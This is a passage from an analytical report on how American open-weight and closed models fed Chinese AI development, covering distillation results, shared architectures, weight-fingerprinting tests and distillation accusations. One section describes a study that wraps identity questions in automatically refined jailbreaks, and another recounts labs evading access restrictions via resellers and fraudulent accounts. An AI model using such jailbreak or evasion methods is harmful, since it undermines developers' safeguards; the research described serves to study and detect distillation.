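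*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two versions of the same OLMo 2 model instead of models from different families. One version comes from the end of ordinary pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens into the next stage. Both were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the later version gained more on average, so a small amount of additional training had changed how the base responded.

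These findings cast doubt on some of the 2025 evidence that Qwen was the better base. If a model has memorised part of a test, its improvement on that test is weak evidence of how useful it would be to a laboratory with new problems. The Countdown result is more convincing because both models began at a similar level and success depended more on searching for a solution than on recalling mathematics.

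### What can a thousand examples do?

If a strong base model already has most of the reasoning ability, a few examples should be enough to bring it out. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this by building s1-32B. They collected 59,029 questions and used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a closed Google model, to generate reasoning for each. They discarded faulty examples and questions that either of two ordinary Qwen models could answer, then chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favoring long solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

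The AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, MATH-500 from 84.0% to 92.6%, and GPQA from 49.0% to 56.6%. The AIME gain was half that of DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student, with one eight-hundredth as many examples. The new AIME score was also slightly higher than that of DeepSeek's control after more than 5 million attempts of its own. The team then made the model reason longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised the AIME score to 56.7%.

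The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on 1,000 random examples gave a score of 36.7% on AIME, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, only one problem more than training on the chosen 1,000. Nearly half of the chosen solutions were wrong, which is consistent with Gandhi's finding that models could still learn good habits from wrong answers.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base had already learned to reason during pretraining and that their examples merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the result. But s1-32B used only one base, from a family that others suspect memorised test problems, so the result may not carry over to Llama. Without the "Wait" trick, s1-32B also scored 22.6 points below DeepSeek's student on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever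 close that gap. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version, s1.1, replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's.

If pretraining has already put the ability to reason into the base, publishing the base gives rivals most of what they need for a reasoning model, and they can get the rest from almost any capable teacher. If the ability comes mainly from training on hundreds of thousands of good solutions, access to the teacher is the scarcer resource. The 2025 results support a mixture of the two. A small set of examples produced much of the gain on a strong base, but the last part took either a much larger set or a better teacher.

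### Distillation onto open bases in 2026

Newer models have since passed the scores above, and researchers now use harder tests and stronger teachers. They still find that the base model limits the distilled one.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports the results of training Llama-3.2-3B on the reasoning of three much stronger closed models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. The starting score is so low that the untuned model was probably failing to answer in the right form. Training on questions and final answers alone raised the score to only 3.43%, so most of the gain came from the written reasoning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the student reached just 16.3% with the best of the three teachers, compared with 11.3% from questions and answers alone. The stronger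 models could not make this small base good at hard mathematics, at least with the amount of training in the experiment.

A strong base can improve without any teacher. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples. Fine-tuning the model on its own correctly answered solutions and changing how it ran during the test raised its score under a time limit from 26.81% to 44.03%. The untuned model scores 42.36% with no time limit, so the changes mainly made an existing ability usable within the limit.

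A better teacher doesn't reliably produce a better student, either. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) pairs many teachers and students and finds that teachers with 671 and 235 billion weights often did worse than QwQ-32B, a much smaller Qwen model. R1 was often a poor teacher for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, and OpenAI's gpt-oss often taught other families' models badly, perhaps because its style of reasoning was too unlike their own. The French company Mistral reports in *Ministral 3* (2026) that a weaker teacher gave better results during pretraining, and that its stronger teacher helped only in the later stages of training. *TraceForge* (2026) proposes studying such effects by training copies of one Qwen base on the same prompts and varying only the source of the reasoning and answers.

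The value of a reasoning teacher also depends on the task. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), students with under a billion weights learned to summarise and label text from one of two teachers of equal size. On summaries, students of an R1 model scored 75.1, while students of an ordinary Llama scored 56.9, about the same as without distillation. On sorting texts into fixed categories, the two groups scored 57.8 and 55.3, and the teachers tied. A reasoning teacher might therefore help an intelligence unit a lot if it wanted small models to write readable summaries, but would help little if it wanted them to sort reports.

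### Who gained from the Llama student?

DeepSeek gained reach, because far more people could run the 70-billion-weight student than R1 itself. Meta's weights didn't make R1 any better.

Llama's users gained more, because DeepSeek says its distilled models outperform the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Anyone who relied on Llama, including American companies, could download a better reasoner that Meta had not had to train. DeepSeek also published the method. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, one outside researcher said R1 had been "quite influential" in the field. The American model supplied general knowledge and language, and the Chinese laboratory added new reasoning skill.

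The PLA laboratory stood to gain the same as any other downloader, and it would have lost little by using the Qwen-32B student instead. That model scored 2.6 points higher than the Llama student on AIME, 3.1 lower on GPQA and almost the same on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (57.2% against 57.5%). DeepSeek could also have tried distilling onto Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open-weight model almost the same size as the Llama. It had already used that Qwen model for comparison in its own safety tests. By January 2025, then, the American base saved little or no time for anyone who wanted a model for mathematics or programming.

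Losing the teacher would have hurt more. The control suggests that a laboratory with Qwen's 32-billion-parameter base and no teacher would have scored about 47% on AIME instead of 73%, after far more computation. The United States could not have withheld R1, and s1-32B achieved half the gain using a closed American teacher available to its developers through an ordinary online service.

Restriction advocates can reasonably object that mathematics and programming tests understate what Llama contributed. A larger base may contain more general knowledge, and the small lead on GPQA is weak evidence that it does. A base that Meta trained mainly on English text may also be better at reading American sources, which could matter more than AIME scores to an analyst of American forces. DeepSeek compared the students on mathematics, science and programming, so its results don't rule this out.

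## Did China's leading labs start from American open models?

China's leading laboratories say they borrowed Llama's design but not its weights. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the start-up 01.AI closely followed Meta's network layout in their first general models, but pretrained the weights themselves. Other Chinese teams did start from Meta's weights, especially in 2023, and so did DeepSeek when it distilled R1 into two Llama models. Journalists, Chinese researchers and a witness before the US Senate have often conflated borrowing the design with borrowing the weights.

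### The design that the labs shared

Meta's Llama uses the transformer architecture that Google researchers published in 2017, with a few later changes. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its own open models, traced the main changes to their inventors, none of whom worked at Meta.

| Design choice | What it does | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Lets one part of a layer's calculation scale another part up or down, which slightly improves quality | Google Brain, 2020 |
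| Rotary positional embeddings (RoPE) | Encode how far apart two tokens are in a text | Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, 2021 |
| Pre-normalisation | Rescales the numbers before each main calculation, which keeps training stable | Several groups, including Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia |
| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory by letting parts of the network share stored information about earlier tokens | Google Research, 2023 |

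Chinese laboratories could have read about all of these without Meta's help, and Chinese researchers had invented one of them and worked on another. Meta's contribution was to show that a particular combination worked well at large scale.

In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) write that Alibaba's team adopted the approach of Meta's LLaMA because many people considered it the best open model. They made changes such as adding extra adjustable terms to the attention layers and using higher numerical precision in part of RoPE. For their vocabulary, they started with one published by another American company, OpenAI, and added common Chinese characters and words, for a total of about 152,000 tokens.

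Qwen-7B has the same width, number of layers and number of attention heads as LLaMA-7B, but Alibaba pretrained it on 2.4 trillion tokens of its own data. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, Qwen-7B scored 63.5 and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 32.5. On MMLU, which is in English, they scored 58.2 and 46.8. Most of the difference probably comes from the training data. Alibaba included more Chinese text and mixed in examples of questions and tasks, which tend to raise scores on tests like these.

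01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023, followed a similar course. According to its technical report, *Yi* (2024), the company pretrained its Yi models from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. It adapted its code from LLaMA's, used grouped-query attention in its small model as well as its large one, and built a new 64,000-token vocabulary, twice the size of LLaMA's. The company tried other designs but decided that a standard one was enough if the data was good. It put most of its effort into filtering web pages and removing duplicates.

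DeepSeek's first general language model, which it described in a January 2024 report, also largely followed LLaMA's structure, but DeepSeek trained the weights from scratch. Its later models moved much further from Meta's design.

These accounts come from companies with an interest in appearing independent, but Yi-34B's dimensions support 01.AI's account. Its layers are 7,168 numbers wide, while those of the LLaMA model closest in size are 6,656 wide, so 01.AI could not simply have loaded Meta's weights into its network. The same argument doesn't work for Qwen-7B, because its main dimensions match LLaMA's.

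### The dispute over Yi

01.AI released Yi-34B on 6 November 2023. Within days, a developer pointed out on Hugging Face that the model used "exactly" Llama's structure but that 01.AI had renamed two tensors, the blocks of numbers that hold a model's weights (TechNode, 2023). To some readers, the renaming looked like an attempt to hide the model's origin.

The complaint was about compatibility, because programs written for Llama look up each tensor by name and fail on an identical network that uses other names. The developer Hartford opened the original discussion under the username ehartford. In it, 01.AI agreed to restore the Llama names, and another participant noted that Yi's tokenizer was new. The company called the renaming an "oversight", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. Hartford told the newspaper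 that sharing an architecture was normal and that such models differ in their training data.

In February 2024 the New York Times still presented Yi as evidence that China's AI industry relied on American technology, in an article that Deccan Herald reprinted as *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* (2024). The article said that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology and trained its system with new data, which readers could easily take to mean that the company had continued training Meta's weights. EleutherAI attributed the claim to a misreading of the Hugging Face discussion. Meta had released neither Llama 2's training data nor its training code, so 01.AI had to build its own versions of both.

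EleutherAI is right about the weights but goes too far when it argues that Yi is no more "built on" Llama than on PaLM, a Google model that the public never received. 01.AI says in its own report that it based its code on LLaMA's implementation. Google had published a description of PaLM but no equivalent code for 01.AI to adapt. Llama therefore saved the company some engineering, though far less than trained weights would have.

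### Chinese models that did reuse Llama's weights

Many smaller teams took the cheaper route of adapting an existing model. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) describes one of the best-known examples, which appeared in April 2023, two months after LLaMA. The three researchers started with Meta's original weights and trained the model to work in Chinese.

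LLaMA's vocabulary covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters and split each of the rest into three or four tokens. The team trained a Chinese tokenizer with 20,000 entries and merged it with Meta's. A 28-character sample sentence now took 16 tokens instead of 35, so the model could process Chinese about twice as fast. The team then continued LLaMA's pretraining on Chinese text using LoRA, training only 2–6% of the weights with at most 48 mid-range graphics cards.

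The larger of its two text collections was 120 gigabytes. A Chinese character normally takes three bytes, so this is about 40 billion characters, or some 23 billion tokens with the new vocabulary. Meta had pretrained the LLaMA models of the same sizes on about a trillion tokens. Three researchers therefore got a usable Chinese model with roughly 2% as much training text, and they published the weights and training scripts for others to use.

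| Model | What came from Llama | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese LLaMA (April 2023) | Layout, most of the vocabulary, weights | LLaMA |
| Qwen (2023) | Layout, with changes | None (trained from scratch) |
| Yi-34B (November 2023) | Layout and code | None (trained from scratch) |
| DeepSeek's first general model (report of January 2024) | Most of the layout | None (trained from scratch) |
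| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (January 2025) | Layout, vocabulary, weights | Llama 3.3 70B |

Some Chinese researchers reportedly thought the country's companies relied too heavily on Meta's Llama models. In March 2024, scientists at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence told Premier Li Qiang that China had "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" in generative AI, according to Mendoza (2024), who cites a South China Morning Post report.

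Restriction advocates can fairly cite this warning, since it came from people who knew the industry and had no reason to flatter Meta. But a research institute that speaks to the head of government also has reason to stress a weakness that state funding could fix. The warning is also vague about what "reliance" meant. The term fits the many small projects that resembled Chinese LLaMA, but by then Alibaba, 01.AI and DeepSeek had all published models with weights of their own. Mendoza's article also wrongly describes Llama as a system developers used to train ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months before the first LLaMA.

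### Wynn-Williams's testimony

On 9 April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Llama "has contributed significantly to Chinese advances in AI technologies like DeepSeek". She also said one could draw a "straight line" from briefings Meta gave Chinese officials, starting in 2015, to China's development of military models based on Llama.

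Most of her written testimony is about other matters, including censorship tools, user data and Meta's efforts to enter the Chinese market, and she said she had documents to support her account of these. In her statement, she gave no document, technical comparison or named source for the claim about DeepSeek, and didn't specify whether DeepSeek used Llama's weights, its design or something else. She also couldn't have seen any such help first-hand as an employee, because she joined the company in 2011 and left nearly seven years later, about five years before Meta released LLaMA.

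Meta called Wynn-Williams's claims false, according to eWeek. But a blanket denial is hard to reconcile with the technical record, at least on DeepSeek. DeepSeek's first general model largely followed LLaMA's structure, and two of its six distilled models contain Llama's weights. If her word "contributed" includes these uses, she was partly right.

"Significantly" is harder to defend. DeepSeek became famous for R1, which it trained from its own V3 model, and V3's design differs from Llama's in two major ways. First, V3 uses a mixture of experts, selecting a few small sub-networks, or experts, for each token, whereas every Llama model Meta had released by then used all its weights. Second, V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which needs much less memory because it stores a compressed record of earlier tokens. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains how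 the two features together make a large model cheaper to run.

The "straight line" claim has even less support. Wynn-Williams was probably referring to news about ChatBIT, but her statement does not connect ChatBIT's makers to the briefings, which began eight years before LLaMA existed.

### Can outsiders detect inherited weights?

When a company publishes its model's weights, outsiders can compare them with those of the suspected parent model instead of relying on the company's word. The best-known attempt to do this involved two Chinese companies.

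In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had made its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), proposes that Huawei "upcycled" the smaller model, which means copying an ordinary network's weights into a mixture of experts and training the result further. Huawei had said it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens.

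Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the weights vary within each layer's attention matrices. This gave four curves per model, one for each type of matrix, from the first layer to the last. They standardised the curves and calculated the correlation between those of different models, where 1 is a perfect match. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also found a strong resemblance between an older Qwen model and a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from it.

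Researchers disagree about how much such a score proves. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that the measure gives high values even for models with independent origins. But *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports that the same measure correctly classified 99.6% of cases on LeaFBench, a standard set of related and unrelated models. Both results can be true if the cut-off for calling two models related is high enough, but then 0.927 could be above or below it. The measure also reduces each matrix to a single number, so two companies might get similar curves by using similar designs and training settings.

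Other evidence against Huawei was suggestive. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that Huawei's published code contained a copyright notice naming "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code but, as with Yi, reusing code is different from reusing weights. A former Huawei employee also claimed that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news.

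Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The company had a lot at stake because it was promoting Pangu as the first large model built entirely on its Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Huawei acknowledged using open-source code and said it had properly labelled and licensed all of it. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives. The dispute remains unsettled, and Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models "of unclear origin".

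#### A stronger test

Zhang and Goldstein compare the weights more directly. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Each position in the list is like an axis on a graph. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, so two independent models end up with unrelated axes, even if they are trained on the same text. A model that starts from another model's weights largely keeps that model's axes, even after a lot of further training.

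The test takes the tokens that both models have in common and finds the rotation that best maps one set of embeddings onto the other. It then calculates a score, c, for how closely the axes line up. If the models have n axes and are unrelated, the probability of such a good match is at most roughly

p = n! × e^(−c²/2).

The factor n!, the number of possible orders of n axes, accounts for the possibility that someone shuffled the axes to hide the copying. For a small model with 896 axes, c must exceed about 102 for chance to be an implausible explanation.

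Zhang and Goldstein tried this on a model of that size, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They deleted its embeddings, gave it an American tokenizer and trained it on 12 billion tokens. The score rose to 326, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10^20,806. The rest of the network still used the old axes, so the new embeddings formed along them. In a separate experiment, models that started from different random numbers showed no significant match, even after training on the same data.

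Comparing weights can't always reveal a model's origins. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) uses another measure of the distance between models' weights, which runs from 0 for identical models to about 1.57 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuned models were typically 0.14 from their parents. Distilled models were about 0.48 from their bases but 1.57 from their teachers, so the measure can identify a distilled model's base but not its teacher. Models that had been through long further pretraining were typically 1.44 from their parents, almost as far apart as unrelated models. A company with enough computing power could therefore hide a borrowed base from this measure by pretraining it further. Ritch did not test the measure against deliberate attempts to hide a base.

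Ritch's results also offer some independent evidence about Alibaba's Qwen models. One of his test sets includes Qwen models from version 1.5 to version 3, along with Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and treats models from different companies as unrelated. By his measure, nearly all pairs of models from different companies were further apart than known parents and children. That would be unlikely if recent Qwen models were lightly altered copies of Llama 3. This test set did not compare the first Qwen with the first LLaMA.

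None of these methods works on a model that its owner keeps private. If the PLA runs a system on a closed network, outsiders have no weights to compare and must depend on papers, procurement notices and leaks.

### Borrowing among Chinese labs

By 2025 Chinese laboratories were copying each other's designs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released that July, uses a DeepSeek-V3-style design, with the same compressed attention and a similar mixture of experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese-language review, gives the models' sizes.

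| Model | Total weights | Weights active per token | Experts per layer | Experts selected per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 236 billion | 21 billion | 160 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 384 | 8 |

Moonshot adapted DeepSeek's design, as DeepSeek had earlier adapted Meta's. It made the network larger and used a smaller share of it for each token but, as far as anyone can tell, did not copy the weights. Zhang and Goldstein found no statistically significant relationship between the weights of Kimi K2 and those of DeepSeek-V3, and they class Kimi K2 as independently developed.

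The review places Qwen3 in the same broad family as these models, although the laboratories differ in how they spread work among the experts. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) still lists grouped-query attention, SwiGLU and RoPE, older components that the first Llama generations helped make standard. Weights also circulated within China. DeepSeek, for example, used Qwen for early trials and for most of its distilled models.

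### What did Llama give the labs besides weights?

Llama gave Chinese laboratories a design they knew would work at large scale, where choices that help a small model may fail. But Meta's LLaMA paper described most of that design, so withholding only the weights would not have kept it from rivals. Even if Meta had also withheld the paper, Google's publications would still have described the main parts.

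The release also led programmers to write so much software for Llama that a new model with a different layout or different tensor names was at a disadvantage, as the Yi dispute showed. A laboratory that copied Llama's layout could use existing software to fine-tune, shrink and run its own model. Meta benefited too, because outside engineers were improving software that worked with its models.

Llama was also a common test bed. Bai and colleagues compared Qwen with LLaMA and Llama 2 at several sizes, so they could see whether their data and training were competitive. A company can also buy access to a closed model and test it, but it usually can't find out the model's size, so it can't tell whether a better score comes from better training or just more weights. Engineers with an open model can also load its weights into their own code and check that the outputs match before starting a long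 training run.

The effect on skills is the hardest to measure. Anyone with rented hardware could use the published scripts for Chinese LLaMA to practise extending a model's vocabulary, continuing its pretraining and fine-tuning it. Some of these people presumably went on to work on larger models, but no public study has counted them. They could also have practised on other open models, such as BLOOM or ChatGLM, though LLaMA was better than most alternatives in early 2023.

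The best evidence that all this mattered is 01.AI's speed. TechNode dates its founding to June 2023, only five months before it released Yi-34B. A new company could hardly have invented a network design, written all the software and trained a competitive model in that time. It could have taken the design from published papers, but ready-made code and compatible tools must have made the work faster. Withholding Llama's weights would mainly have deprived the leading labs of these conveniences, and they would still have trained their own models. Qwen and DeepSeek are therefore largely independent substitutes for Llama, as Commey assumes in the calculation, although all of these companies depended on open research.

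## How much did Chinese developers take from closed American models?

Chinese laboratories probably took a lot of training data from closed American models, but nobody has published a measurement of how much the data helped them. Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling a newer Claude model to make Kimi K3. Any share of China's progress that came from distilling closed models should not be attributed to open weights. Withholding weights would not have prevented this distillation, since Anthropic had never published Claude's.

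### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

The most detailed accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the three companies got around this restriction through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company wanted from Claude |
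|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming; using and coordinating software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with tools; programming and data analysis; operating a computer; interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; rewording answers on politically sensitive subjects |

Developers can also use a teacher model to grade a student model's answers. A simple program could check R1's answers to mathematics problems but could not grade an essay or a plan, which a strong model can score against written criteria. If Claude does the grading, the student learns from Claude's judgement without copying any of its sentences.

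Sixteen million exchanges would be a lot of data for fine-tuning but very little for pretraining. If each one yielded 5,355 tokens, the average length of the examples DeepSeek used for its own distilled models, the total would be about 90 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on more than 160 times as many, so the three companies still had to pretrain their own base models. But s1-32B was fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, so even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been valuable.

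Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with its published product plans. Anthropic also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

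Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic described the account records without publishing them. Anthropic's count is an estimate, because the resellers also carried unrelated requests and someone had to judge which exchanges were for training. Anthropic competes with the three companies and argues that the findings strengthen the case for controls on chip exports, which it supports. None of this makes the count wrong.

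OpenAI had made a similar complaint on 12 February, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and had begun raising the issue privately soon after R1's release, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI wrote in the memo that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to a Reuters report carried by The News.

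*China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to the same committee by an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, includes more of the memo. OpenAI had seen suspicious activity from several major Chinese developers and some university laboratories, and had also reported distillation from Russia. It said developers now used its models not only to write examples but also to filter training data and stand in for human graders.

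OpenAI singled out DeepSeek, but DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted. It may have relied more on OpenAI's models than on Claude, or Anthropic may have detected less of its traffic.

### Was Kimi K3 distilled from Claude?

The White House took up the companies' complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government agencies a memorandum on foreign "industrial-scale" distillation. In it, he accused foreign entities, mainly based in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models, Asia Times reported.

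The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described this as "cracking into" American networks, which is misleading because a fraudulent account gives access only to a closed model's answers, whereas a break-in could give an intruder its weights. The newspaper also reports a concession in the memorandum that foreign developers can't replicate the full capabilities of the American models this way. According to ASIS International, Kratsios warned that their products could appear to match American ones on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

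On 22 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios made a more specific charge on X, writing that the company had carried out large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Chow (2026) points out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios did not present evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Moonshot denied building K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations, according to AsiaOne.

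Several AI researchers also objected, calling the accusations "political" and "reckless" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Some pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's technical innovations. Others argued that copying a model's outputs isn't intellectual property theft because nobody holds copyright in them. The legal argument may be right, but it has no bearing on whether Claude's answers made K3 better.

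The timing is more relevant. Anthropic first launched Fable on 9 June, 36 days before Moonshot released K3 on 15 July. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, dated Fable's release to 1 July and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The July date is probably when Fable returned after the shutdown that followed the Commerce Department's order.

Even 36 days is very little time to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights, so Fable can hardly have shaped K3's base, but it would be enough for some final fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the much smaller s1-32B took under half an hour, and MiniMax reportedly redirected its data collection within a day. Xian's joke is a good reply to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable, but not to the claim that Fable's answers improved K3. Moonshot could also have used the 3.4 million exchanges with older Claude models that Anthropic had already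 attributed to it. Those exchanges are better documented than any use of Fable, although no public evidence shows that they went into K3.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and of using others in Thailand. He said Moonshot "likely" did this to train its models, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. If that is true, it weakens the case that distillation mainly explains K3. Moonshot would have needed large numbers of advanced chips chiefly to train a large base model of its own, and those chips may have mattered more than access to Claude. Anthropic replies to such arguments that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. That is reasonable where a laboratory uses Claude to set tasks or grade answers for reinforcement learning, because the laboratory's own model must then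 make many attempts.

### Why would a Chinese model call itself Claude?

Some people infer distillation when a model misidentifies itself. Mahmood, for example, cites V3's tendency to call itself ChatGPT as a sign of how much DeepSeek had taken from OpenAI. The most systematic test is in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, a team based mainly at Chinese research institutions.

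The team began with 50 questions, such as "Which team or company developed you?", in several languages. A program then wrapped the questions in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its instructions, and kept refining the jailbreaks that worked. Another model compared the answers with the facts. The "strict" score is the share of attempts in which a model identified itself as another developer's, such as Claude or GPT.

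Alibaba's closed Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-V3 and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus gave the most suspicious answers. Qwen-Max and V3 each had a strict score of 0.25. References to Claude made up 32% of Qwen-Max's strict errors, so it mentioned Claude in roughly 8% of all attempts.

These errors show that a model was probably trained on text about Claude or by Claude, but not how the developer got that text. The public web is full of chatbot conversations, and a developer that collects web pages will pick up some of them without opening an account. Some of the jailbreaks also involved role play, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge can itself cause a model to misidentify itself.

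The score also depends on how carefully a developer cleans up the model afterwards. The 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 scored 0.208 as a base model and 0.001 after instruction tuning, although the tuning can't have removed whatever the base model had learned from other models. Microsoft's Phi-4, which its developers deliberately trained on GPT outputs, did not have the highest score and usually named Microsoft as its developer. Meta's base Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.288, higher than Qwen-Max. ByteDance's Doubao, a Chinese model, made almost no such errors. A high score could therefore mean heavy distillation or just careless cleanup.

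Qwen-Max often began by refusing to play a role and then introduced itself as Claude, in wording strikingly similar to Claude's own. This pattern is more specific than a stray mention of another model's name, such as ChatGPT, so it is somewhat better evidence that Alibaba used Claude's answers. It doesn't show whether Alibaba used a thousand of them or ten million.

The team also measured how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17, compared with 3.63 for Llama 3.1 and 4.24 for an earlier version of GPT-4o. The measure does respond to training on another model's answers, since a small Qwen model's score rose with each pass of fine-tuning on the test data. But a model distilled from another can still score low for similarity to it. On a set of mathematics problems, the Llama model that DeepSeek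 openly distilled from R1 scored only 3.78 for similarity to R1, while a Google reasoning model with no acknowledged link to OpenAI's o1-preview scored 4.43 for similarity to o1-preview.

Lee and colleagues say only that the errors *potentially* indicate distillation. Cheung (2026) overstates this finding in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a July review for the Jamestown Foundation, by writing that the research has shown Chinese models to be distilled from Western ones. Cheung adds that the study supports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the government had found American watermarks in many Chinese models. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer deliberately puts into a model's text, so it would be better evidence than a mistaken name. However, Cheung cites only a news report of Bessent's remark and no test results.

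### What the military papers contain

Reuters and Cheung worked partly from the same material. Their combined review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers use distillation widely. Those documents include projects such as shrinking image models for drones, for which Reuters names no American teacher model. Reuters and Cheung describe only a few uses of closed American models in detail, and these are fairly modest.

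#### GPT-3.5 and the PLA's code

The best-known case is PLA Unit 96941's 2025 paper on summarising software code. According to Reuters, the unit used GPT-3.5 to process "sensitive military source code", which would mean it sent military code to an American company.

You, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in the abstract of *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* that many organisations find it unacceptable to send their code to an untrusted third party. As an alternative, the researchers train an open-source model with 350 million weights on example outputs from GPT-3.5. The abstract doesn't mention military code.

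It also follows, almost line by line, the abstract of an American paper, *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023). Both define a code summary, praise ChatGPT's ability to write one, object to sending code to outsiders and propose the same solution with a model of the same size. Su and McMillan, at the University of Notre Dame, asked GPT-3.5 for one-sentence descriptions of 2.15 million pieces of Java code from open-source programs, then released the responses as a dataset.

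The PLA researchers could therefore have downloaded the GPT-3.5 summaries, trained a small model on them and run it on military code inside their own network, without sending anything to OpenAI. The body of the paper may describe work on the unit's own code, but sending secret code to GPT-3.5 would have defeated the purpose of the method. Reuters' account is possible but less likely.

The military gain was also narrow. In Su and McMillan's tests, programmers preferred GPT-3.5's code summaries to the original human-written ones in 80% of comparisons, and a model small enough to run on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card could imitate them. Such a tool helps engineers understand and maintain old software, but it doesn't give them GPT-3.5's other abilities, let alone those of a 2025 frontier model.

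The paper gives only the unit's number and a Beijing address, and the two reviews also describe the unit differently. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung says it may belong to the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that force has the unit numbers beginning with 96. Both could be right, since a missile force also needs intelligence and computer specialists.

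#### Claude 3 Haiku and the text classifier

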